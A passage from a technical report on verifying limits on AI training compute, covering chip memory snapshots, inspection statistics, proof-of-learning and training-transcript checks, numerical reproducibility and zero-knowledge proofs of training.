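
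Most of these savings depend on finding the weights in the chip's memory. During training, that memory also holds gradients, activations and optimizer state, which are also long arrays of numbers, and different programs put them in different places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns against simple shortcuts. For instance, software can't assume that whatever enters a cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model, since the cluster may generate synthetic data itself. The paper does mention some clues, such as how weights are used in the operations that combine chips' results during training.

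Shavit suggests two ways around the problem. In the first, the prover states which memory regions hold the weights, and the firmware logs those regions together with the compiled code running on the chip. Later, the verifier matches the compiled code to source code that the prover supplies and works out where the program stored its weights. Standard libraries such as PyTorch could make this easier by allocating memory more predictably. The source code is a trade secret, so the comparison would have to happen somewhere that keeps it confidential.

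In the second way, a server that the verifier trusts checks and signs the prover's code, and the firmware runs only signed code, much as Apple's devices run only signed apps. The verifier then knows the memory layout in advance. This is more intrusive, and it would be awkward for developers who change their code many times a day or whose software generates chip-level code as it runs.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 report, outlines a more general approach: logging the programs that run on the chip and the state of its memory, and describing the workload as a graph of computations on blocks of memory and transfers between chips. A verifier could check the graph by recomputing random parts of it. The verifier could then identify the weights by how the computation uses them. The project still has to find a format for the description that is specific enough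 to check and flexible enough for real workloads, without making the logs too complicated to analyze.

Of these, logging the prover's claim and checking it later seems the easiest to start with, because the chip doesn't have to analyze the program. If the prover names the wrong region, the true weights are lost, but the logged code can still show that the claim was false. The firmware could avoid losing the weights by copying the whole memory, which would take the full 1.25 seconds.

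### Exempting other work

Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific simulations, which have no neural network weights to record. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a network or doing something the rules exempt. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also includes among its unsolved problems how to prove that a large workload is not AI.

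Classifiers can distinguish AI training from other workloads when operators cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites 95% accuracy in identifying training across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguise their workloads, and O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to do this by adding irrelevant computation.

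Shavit proposes that every chip save occasional snapshots of its memory and code, so that the verifier can decide afterward which ones deserve attention. Compilers for scientific software could also sign the programs they produce. Inference is easier to cover, because the firmware can record the model's weights as it does during training.

Until something of this kind works, Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt, including some for teaching and small research projects. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor. This is a serious concession, because exempting just 1% of the stock in the worked example would leave 1,000 H100s unmonitored. They could complete the 9.9 × 10²⁴ run in about 115 days at full nominal speed, or in less than ten months at 40% of it. Exempt chips would therefore need some other restriction. Shavit suggests limiting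 how they connect to one another, but leaves open how a verifier would confirm those connections. He also hopes that verifiers would press provers to opt in more chips over time.

### Runs spread over several owners

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run. Suppose ten provers each own 100,000 H100s and share the run from the example, so that each supplies about 31 chips. A verifier that makes 771 inspections a year at only one of them has about a 21% chance of catching the run. Making 771 at each of the ten raises the chance back to 90%. Splitting a run therefore doesn't help the provers avoid detection if one verifier, or several that share their findings, inspects every owner at the same rate.

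Shavit proposes this for international agreements, treating all the provers as one prover that owns the world's chips. He estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

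A stricter limit would require more inspectors. MIRI's draft agreement sets its cap at 10²⁴ operations, and catching a run of that size among 10 million H100s would take about 764,000 inspections a year. At the same rate of 1,000 inspections per inspector a year, that would require 764 inspectors, still a modest number for an international agency. Finding the world's chips is probably harder than staffing the inspections, since C in the formula includes only chips that the verifier knows about.

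### Prototypes

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a working prototype of the snapshot firmware, so the overheads above are estimates. Ansari rates a related mechanism, counting operations on the chip, as technically plausible but also lacking working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of snapshot logging as medium and expect it to take one to five years. They think it is probably worth trying on existing chips, although it would add more security on chips with stronger protections.

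Liu and Sharma's system, tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, is the closest working system to on-chip snapshots. It records a hash of the data for every update, along with a sketch of the weights and a hash of the optimizer state before and after. These records form a signed chain that nobody can edit without breaking it. The system was designed to make research results trustworthy, and the trainer runs it as software. It can therefore show that a declared run took place as described, but if the trainer switches it off for another run, there is no record of that run. Firmware that takes snapshots regardless of the trainer's wishes is meant to record those runs too.

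Other researchers are working on ways to examine a chip's memory from outside. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes memory challenges, in which a verifier's device requests random pieces of the data that a machine is supposed to hold and times the responses. Local memory responds in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can use this difference to tell one server's memory from another's.

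If the verifier first fills memory with random numbers, a challenge can also show that the memory holds no hidden data. After early experiments on H200s, samdorey estimated in *Memory Wipes* that wiping a GB200 system, a newer NVIDIA model, would take about 24 hours. Wiping one compute tray without its disks would take an estimated 43 minutes. Unlike a snapshot, which records what a machine holds in the middle of a job, wiping establishes its contents at the start.

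Cankaya's working paper treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps on the network cables. It argues that researchers should give low priority to building accelerators that two rival states could both trust, because neither state can rule out hidden flaws in such complex chips. If that is right, snapshot firmware suits a government supervising its own companies, or a verifier that can inspect the chips often, better than it suits rival states relying on the firmware alone.

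## Matching a snapshot to a training record

An inspector cannot tell from a logged hash, or from the weight shard that was hashed, what training produced the weights. An inspector with a full copy of the shard would still not know the values of the model's other shards or how many there are.

Shavit would require the prover to account for the shard with a training transcript, which contains the run's settings (including its random seed), its data in order, and the weight checkpoints saved along the way. A false transcript is extremely unlikely to match the recorded shard by accident, because a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values even with every weight rounded to one bit. The prover needs a transcript for every run that appears in an inspected chip's log, however small, because the verifier can't tell from a shard whether the run was large.

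The obvious test, re-running the whole transcript, would take as much computation as the original training and expose the prover's data, code and weights. It also wouldn't reproduce the shard exactly, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic build up over a run. And the prover might find a second transcript that fits the same shard. In the crudest attempt, the prover would claim that the shard was the random starting point and that training had not begun.

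### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out a cheaper check for a different purpose. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a stolen model, and companies to be able to check training that they had outsourced. The method works like this:

1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. The trainer also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples.
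2. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They must either look like a sample from the claimed random distribution or come from an earlier model with a proof of its own.
4. For each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier ranks the k-step updates by size and re-runs the Q largest.
5. The verifier accepts the record if every recomputed checkpoint W′ is within a tolerance δ of the recorded checkpoint W, that is, if d(W, W′) ≤ δ for some measure of distance d.

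The tolerance has to be larger than the reproduction error of an honest run and smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. Jia and colleagues tested whether such a tolerance exists by training image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. Repeating the entire run gave an error of about 95% of that distance. Saving the weights once per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the error well below that level.

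The verifier re-runs Q × k steps per epoch. With 390 steps per epoch, k = 39 and Q = 1, it re-runs a tenth of the training. Jia and colleagues check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts should show up among the large ones. But this lets a forger predict which segments will be checked, and later researchers published forgeries that passed the original checks.

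The test of the starting weights is sensitive when nobody is trying to fool it. The CIFAR-10 model's weights failed it after an average of seven updates, when the model was still barely better than guessing. The test is much weaker against a forger who chooses weights that merely look random.

### Proof-of-training-transcript

A thief who steals a model has its final weights but no record of its training, and gains nothing from forging a record if that costs more than training the model again. A prover hiding a forbidden run has the true record and can base the forgery on it. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the original run cost, for example by paying double to train a forbidden model without getting caught. The verifier has a logged hash for only one shard of the model, so the prover may be able to invent the rest.

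Shavit therefore defines a harder problem, proof-of-training-transcript. A solution has two procedures. The prover follows R when training and reporting, and the verifier uses V to check the transcript. V must accept a true transcript with high probability. A forgery is a transcript that differs from the true one by more than a set amount in its data or settings. The pair (R, V) is J-efficient if V takes at most J time. It is F-hard if nobody can produce forgeries in less than F time that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. The aim is to make F so large that forgery is impractical.

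Read literally, this definition with a small δ₂ allows a forgery that passes half the time. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter standard for a related problem that covers the data but not all the settings. Their verifier must have a probability of at least 1 − δ₂ of rejecting any computationally feasible forgery, where δ₂ is far below one half. They don't claim to have met this standard, and they describe their tests as heuristics.

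Shavit argues informally that forgery isn't much easier when the snapshot contains only a shard of the weights, as long as the shard includes weights from more than one layer. The prover could treat the shard as a small network and invent a training history for it, but the true record wouldn't help with that. It could reuse the true record, but would need fake data that produced exactly the right signals inside the network while the loss still fell plausibly. Or it could invent the surrounding layers, which would need believable training histories too. Nobody has proved that these are the only options.

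The prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run, so the verifier can keep some of them secret. Shavit points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose all its methods either. The rules can also require every run to start from weights that a public generator produces from a short seed. This stops a prover from reporting one long run as several short ones by presenting the final weights of one as the random starting weights of the next.

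### Fixing the data order and the starting weights

Forgers of training records have relied on two freedoms. They can choose starting weights close to the ones they want to reach, and they can make up or reorder training examples so that the gradients push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues remove both by computing the random seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

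Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash function and ∘ joins strings. The prover chooses the 32-bit number r, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the data order. To make up an example that pushes the weights a certain way, the prover has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. The prover can't know this when it writes the example, because those weights depend on the data order, which depends on the finished dataset, including the example.

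Shavit suggests combining advance commitment with the chip's own log. When training starts, the firmware would record a hash of the settings and data, which would prove that the prover committed to them before any snapshot. The prover doesn't yet know what the weights will be when the chip takes a snapshot, so it can't commit to a false transcript that leads to them.

### Memorization tests

The verifier still has to check that the prover used the declared data in the declared order. Choi and colleagues found a way to do this without repeating any training. They define how strongly a checkpoint W has memorized an example d as:

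M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Held-out examples are ones the prover sets aside and never trains on. M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then gradually falls. So if the transcript is true, each checkpoint should fit the data the model trained on just before it unusually well.

To check the order of the training data, the verifier samples examples from the segment between two checkpoints and computes how much M rose for each over that segment. It then counts how many of these increases exceed the median increase for all the training data. About half would if the prover had used some other order, but more than half do in a true transcript. A binomial test gives the probability of such a count arising by chance.

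A second test checks for data that the prover declared but skipped. The verifier finds the tenth of held-out examples for which M rose least and notes the range of their increases. Few of the examples that the model trained on should fall in that range, but about a tenth of any skipped examples should, because they behave like held-out ones. If only 0.5% of a segment's examples fall in the range, the prover can have skipped at most about 5% of the segment. In general, the upper limit λ on the fraction skipped is the segment's share in the range divided by the held-out share.

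Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of the 70-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open models. The table shows the results when they falsified the GPT-2 transcripts in various ways.

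| False transcript | Memorization test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | Memorization of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | The weights change by an unusually large amount |
| Invented checkpoints, averaged from two real ones | No sign of training on the declared data | The held-out loss can look normal |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data skipped | λ separates all three from honest training | Re-running the segment would confirm it |
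| 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of code, added to one segment | No difference | The weights change more than usual, and re-running gives different weights |

The smallest omission tested was 5%, and the test worked across 20 random seeds with just 1% of the data. It was not reliable on the smallest Pythia model. On the largest one tested, which had 1 billion parameters, λ was already about 5% for honest training when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the test could hardly have detected an omission of that size. Memorization was generally clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for checks on frontier training, although even the largest model tested was small by comparison. Memorization was weaker near the end of training, when the step size shrinks.

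Undeclared data is the bigger problem for a rule against forbidden training. Memorization tests can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples to test, but re-running a segment can. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, re-running exposed even an addition of one thirty-second, about 3%, to a single segment. In the full procedure, the verifier therefore recomputes the seed, runs the tests that need little compute on every segment, and re-runs any segments that look suspicious along with a few chosen at random. The random ones are necessary because a prover who added data to every segment would leave no outlier.

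The low-compute tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. They calculate the loss four times for each example in a 1% sample of the data, and each calculation takes a third of the compute of a training step (4 × 1/3 × 1% ≈ 1.3%). Re-running segments of the training adds to this total, by 5.6% per segment if there are only 18. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The tests would also miss small changes to the weights, which can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers).

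### Checking a sample of segments

Random re-running can give strong assurance at a small fraction of the cost of training. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments, 5% of them are false, and an auditor re-runs 1%, which is 100 segments. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a true segment. If the checks are independent, the auditor finds at least one false segment with probability:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

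The number of checks matters far more than the percentage of segments checked. With 1,000 segments, 1% is only 10 checks, and the probability of finding a false segment falls to 40%. The share of false segments matters just as much. If only 10 of the 10,000 are false, 100 checks find one about 10% of the time. These probabilities also depend on re-running always exposing a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the figure in the first example drops to 92%. Sampling therefore works well when segments are falsified throughout a run, but it will probably miss a few false segments unless something else makes the verifier suspicious.

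The prover must not know in advance which segments the auditor will pick, and must not be able to change the record afterward. Several recent systems arrange this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records into a single hash. The prover hands over this hash and can later prove that any record was part of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the prover commits to each epoch's checkpoints this way. A random number generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments the auditor will check. The prover can delete all the other checkpoints, so it never stores more than one epoch's worth plus the chosen segments. This would greatly reduce storage for frontier models, whose checkpoints can take up terabytes each.

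*OVIG* (2026) also has the provider commit to its checkpoints before the draw, and fixes the order of the batches before training starts. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the idea to companies that fine-tune language models for others. The provider saves the complete training state at regular intervals. The auditor restores the last state saved before a chosen step and re-runs everything up to that step. After the provider sealed the record, the tested version drew its random numbers locally rather than from a public source, so an outsider would have to trust whoever drew them.

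Liu and Sharma's system records a sketch of the weights at every update and checks a random 1% of updates during training. The checks detected inserted, removed and substituted text with near certainty in the amounts that earlier researchers considered enough to poison a model, so they cover the additions that memorization tests miss. But the practical version works only if the trainer cannot imitate or alter a disguised program running on its own machine. That may be a fair assumption for a research leaderboard, but it is a strong one when the trainer is a state.

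### A cluster that both sides trust

Re-running a segment requires the actual data, code and weights, which the prover wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes doing it on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The check would go as follows:

1. The prover sends the verifier hashes of the settings, the checkpoints and the training examples in order. It may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the verifier can spot unusual segments.
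2. The verifier chooses segments and gives their hashes to the cluster.
3. The prover loads the actual files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster starts from a saved checkpoint and repeats the training up to the moment of the snapshot. It then compares the relevant part of the resulting weights with the logged shard.
5. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed or failed.

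The same cluster could then check whether the training followed the rule, for example by searching a sample of the data for forbidden material or by testing the finished model on a benchmark.

The verifier must trust the cluster to compute correctly, and the prover must trust that it keeps no data afterward. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. If a prover trains on 100,000 H100s and the verifier re-runs 1% of the segments, the cluster needs about 1,000 H100s, and Shavit thinks each type of training chip may need its own cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to make the cluster smaller. The prover re-runs a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints at closer intervals, and the verifier then picks one of the shorter segments. They repeat this until the segment is short enough for the verifier to check.

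Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle replace the cluster. Shavit considered them too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only updates to a small set of added weights, such as LoRA matrices, on data that the trainer has committed to in advance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a committed model performs on text that the auditor chooses afterward, rather than proving the training itself, so the work required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. This could expose a developer who overstates what a model can do, but it can't help check a compute cap because the proof doesn't cover how much training the model received.

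### Reinforcement learning

Advance commitment requires the whole dataset to exist before training starts. In online reinforcement learning it doesn't, because the model generates its own training data during training. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude this kind of training from their protocol, which leaves a serious gap in checks on reasoning models.

The method extends to data that arrives in large installments. The prover hashes each installment before training on it and derives a new seed. This works as long as each installment is too large for the prover to try different data orders until it finds a convenient one. It doesn't solve the problem for reinforcement learning, because the prover knows the current weights when it generates the next batch. The prover could select or alter the model's attempts to suit a false account, which the commitment was meant to prevent.

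Even the list of tasks may not be known in advance. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Within each batch, DAPO drops the tasks that the model always solves or never solves, so which tasks affect the weights depends on how good the model is at that moment. The paper also explains that tests based on fixed texts don't work here, because the model learns from whether its own answers were correct and has no set text to memorize. The paper instead looks for traces of a task in the trained model's behavior. This might show that the prover used a particular task, but not which attempts produced which update.

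The newer re-running systems only partly solve this problem. OVIG needs a batch schedule that the verifier can reconstruct before training starts, which is impossible when the model generates its own training data. Liu and Sharma record each batch when the trainer uses it, and say that their method works for any self-contained update to the weights. They demonstrated it on language-model pretraining. In reinforcement learning, such a record could show which attempts went into an update, but not whether the model had really produced them.

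A prover could still commit to the pool of tasks, the code that scores the answers and the random seeds used to generate the answers. The verifier could then restore a checkpoint, generate the answers again and compare them with the record. This would be slow because generating the answers takes a long time. The comparison would also have to allow for differences that arise even when the prover is honest, since a tiny rounding difference can change one token and therefore the rest of the answer.

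## Numerical error, low precision and forged training records

Re-running a segment of training seldom reproduces the recorded weights exactly, even when the prover is honest and the verifier has the right data, code and random seed. This is because a chip rounds most numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total, because each intermediate sum is rounded. The effect is easy to see in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between two representable values and rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 again gives 256. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. The same thing happens in the 32-bit format FP32 at about 16.8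 million. Accelerators usually add up BF16 products in something close to FP32, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

Different chips add numbers in different orders because they divide the work differently. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), runs as thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that GPUs with different numbers of compute units split the same multiplication differently, and that memory delays also affect the order of addition. They could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU but got different weights on another type, even with the same software version and seed and with the library's deterministic settings switched on.

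Even random numbers generated from the same seed can differ between GPUs. In one comparison, PyTorch produced identical numbers on every GPU for requests of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 the T40, an older GPU, began to deviate.

### Reproduction error and the tolerance

The reproduction error is the difference between a recorded checkpoint and the one obtained by re-running the same steps. Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

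e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the checkpoint from the re-run, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. If the weights moved a distance of about 10 and the re-run ended 0.5 from Wᵢ, e is about 0.05. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below a tolerance ε, which it sets so that an honest segment fails with probability below a small δ.

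A tight tolerance leads to false accusations. Suppose an honest segment fails 1% of the time. A verifier that checks 100 segments will reject at least one from an honest prover with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the verifier has to raise the tolerance ε until an honest segment fails only about once in 10,000 checks.

A loose tolerance lets false records through. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 segments, a record could depart from real training by a total of about 50 segments' worth of movement without failing any check. Honest errors mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, but checking one segment at a time can't detect whether a record's errors cancel or add up.

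The gap between normal numerical error and a real difference in training depends on the setup. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues that introduced proof-of-learning, repeating a full run gave an error almost as large as the distance between two unrelated models. Srivastava and colleagues found a much wider gap. Models trained on different GPU types ended 1.1 apart on average, while models trained on the same data in different orders ended 133.2 apart. A verifier would therefore have to measure the normal error for each combination of chip, software and model. It should do this on machines it trusts, because a prover who supplied the measurements would have a reason to exaggerate the error.

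### What low precision hides

BF16 stores seven binary digits after the leading one, so values between 1 and 2 are spaced 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078, apart. If a weight is 1.5, an update smaller than 0.0039 in either direction is lost to rounding. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, every gradient between −3.9 and 3.9 therefore leaves the weight unchanged. A verifier who sees only the stored weight can't tell which gradient in that range the chip computed.

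The problem grows as formats shrink:

| Format | Spacing just above 1.0 | Largest update that rounding removes |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000006 |
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| FP8 (the version with more precision) | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| FP4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Most weights in a language model are much smaller than 1, and the spacing between BF16 values is finer for smaller numbers. Near 0.02, the values are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.0001 to a weight of that size therefore changes it by about 0.00012, while adding 0.00005 leaves it unchanged. So a shard still changes from step to step, even though many of its weights stay the same.

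Training in FP8 or FP4 would be impossible if the chip kept the weights only in those formats and always rounded to the nearest value, so developers generally use these formats for the large matrix multiplications and keep a master copy of the weights in BF16 or FP32. They also give each block of numbers a shared scale factor, so that the few available values cover the block's range. If the scale depends on the largest number in the block, replay can be harder, because a tiny difference in that number can change the scale and therefore the rounding of all the others.

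An FP32 master copy of the weights preserves updates that are too small to change the BF16 copy. Suppose a master weight starts at 1.5 and grows by 0.0001 at every step. Its BF16 copy stays at 1.5 for 39 steps and jumps to 1.5078 at the 40th. The jump depends on all 40 updates, so nobody can reproduce it from the BF16 copy alone. A re-run has to start from the master copy and Adam's two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

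One way to shorten the pause for a weight snapshot is to copy only the 2-byte weights. The verifier can compare these with the weights at the end of a re-run, but can't start a re-run from them. The comparison also would not reveal a false master copy that rounds to the same values. The checkpoints in the training transcript therefore need to contain the full state.

Stochastic rounding can also preserve small updates, and it can replace the master copy. The chip rounds up or down at random, with a higher chance of rounding to the nearer value. An update of 0.0001 to a BF16 weight of 1.5 moves it to 1.5078 with a probability of about 1.3% and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average change is correct. But the standard deviation of a single step is about nine times the size of the update, so a verifier without the same random numbers would get a large reproduction error from a genuine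 record.

The transcript therefore has to include the rounding seed, the random number generator, and the order in which the chips assign its outputs to weights. The seed should come from a procedure the prover doesn't control, such as Choi and colleagues' method of deriving it from the training data. Otherwise the prover could try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

### Forged records

Srivastava and colleagues note that published forgeries have passed the original proof-of-learning checks. Choi and colleagues claimed in 2023 that their tests, together with re-running and a fixed data order, caught every attack published by then, though in one place they limit the claim to attacks that scale.

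Srivastava and colleagues object that the memorization tests work only for supervised learning and assume that a model briefly overfits the data it has just seen, which may not always be true. The objection doesn't apply to re-running training segments, but a verifier can re-run only a few of them, and the memorization tests were meant to cover the rest.

Choi and colleagues offered their tests as heuristics, and it appears that no check on training records that takes little compute has been proven secure in general since then. Liu and Sharma proved a property of their weight sketches, but their practical system still assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a program on its own machine. In their November 2026 survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang describe checkpoint replay as taking little compute but offering statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. If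 a check catches all known forgeries, that is useful evidence that it would catch a company that would only copy a published method, but weaker evidence that it would catch a state, which could pay experts to look for a new method and would not publish it.

### Exact replay with recorded rounding

If an honest re-run gave exactly the same bits, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results across different GPUs by computing in a higher precision than necessary and rounding after each layer in both the forward and the backward pass. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

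Rounding fails to make two GPUs' results match when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both GPUs round to whole numbers, and the trainer's computes 1.4999 while the auditor's computes 1.5001. The first rounds to 1 and the second to 2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too and also gets 1.

But the auditor can't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who followed the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer records a direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest representable value, and otherwise marks the entry for the auditor to ignore. This works only if the GPUs' results differ by less than a known bound, which Srivastava and colleagues chose from measurements.

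The method was tested on three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. One task trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch for 100 epochs. The other fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Both tasks used 64-bit computation and rounded the results to 32 bits. In every pairing, the trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. When the results were rounded without using the recorded decisions, the models still diverged.

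| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding log per step, compressed | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Saving GPT-2's weights at every step instead would take 2.78 gigabytes each time, more than 140 times as much as the log. But the log grows with the number of tokens. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so the log took 35 to 39 kilobytes per token. A trillion tokens would produce 35 to 39 petabytes of logs even for this small model, and a frontier model computes far more intermediate values per token.

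Almost all of this storage is wasted, because the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, fewer than one in ten million of the recorded decisions. With slightly coarser rounding, it needed none. Nobody yet knows how to predict which decisions will matter. A trainer whose own chips can repeat a run exactly might avoid most of the storage by regenerating the log for a segment only after the verifier has chosen it.

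A dishonest trainer could try to influence the result through the rounding decisions it records. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis of this to future work, but they expect the effect to be small because the auditor follows few of these decisions and the trainer must still use the declared data and settings. Rounding also changes the weights by less than 1% as much as data order does.

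Once honest runs match exactly, the trainer and the auditor can each combine their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree and compare the top hashes. If these differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the runs differ, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints. The auditor still has to see the weights and data, so the trainer would want the audit done on a trusted cluster.

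### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of kernels that prevents the differences by always adding in the same order. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute many entries in parallel while adding the terms of each one in a fixed sequence. Different GPUs then produce the same bits, without a rounding log.

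Fixing the order of each sum slows computation, because the chip can't rearrange the sum to suit its hardware. On an A100 GPU, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer than with ordinary kernels, and LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. On the smaller T4, training the 1-billion-parameter model took 374% longer. The slowdown was smaller for larger matrices, which leave plenty of parallel work even when the order within each sum is fixed, so large models may be slowed less.

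The comparison also favors RepOps because of the number format used. RepOps supports only FP32, so Arun and colleagues compared it with ordinary FP32 training. Frontier developers train mostly in smaller formats, in which accelerators are many times faster. The method should in principle work in those formats too, but chips follow a common arithmetic standard less consistently there. Each test ran on a single GPU. In a large run, the chips would also have to average their gradients in a fixed order, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

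If a whole cluster used fixed-order kernels, a re-run could reproduce the hashed weight snapshots bit for bit. The prover would then no longer need to store the tens or hundreds of petabytes of copied shards that Shavit's design requires, provided each snapshot was taken between optimizer updates.

### Settling a dispute with a referee

Exact reproduction also makes it possible to settle an argument about a long computation with very little work. Verde, the protocol that RepOps supports, asks two or more parties to run the same training. If their results differ, it proceeds as follows:

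1. Each party sends a referee the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge.
2. The parties re-run that interval with checkpoints closer together. They repeat this until they have found the first training step on which they disagree.
3. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
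4. The referee checks that the inputs and the operation are the right ones. If only the outputs differ, it computes this one operation and rejects the party that got it wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the parties re-run less than 6% of the training (1/20 + 1/400 + …). With 100, they re-run about 1%, but the checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters then take up a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that it takes to run the model.

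Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one party is honest, but the referee accepts a false result if all of them are dishonest. It requires at least twice as much computation as the original run, and its slower kernels add to that. Arun and colleagues designed it for customers who buy computation from strangers, but few states would let a rival repeat an entire training run.

A verifier could still use the procedure for sampled segments. Its trusted cluster might re-run a segment and get different weights, and the prover might insist that the cluster is wrong. If the check allowed a tolerance, the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether the difference was normal numerical error. Exact reproduction would let a third country settle the dispute by computing one operation. The largest operations can be broken into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, so the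 prover would have to reveal much less than the whole model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof needs no honest second party and no tolerance for numerical error. The prover expresses every operation in a training step as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime. It commits to the weights and data, then proves that it has values satisfying all the equations, without revealing those values. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

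Training is harder to prove than inference because it takes much longer, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The proof also has to account for every activation and gradient. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover processes the layers one at a time.

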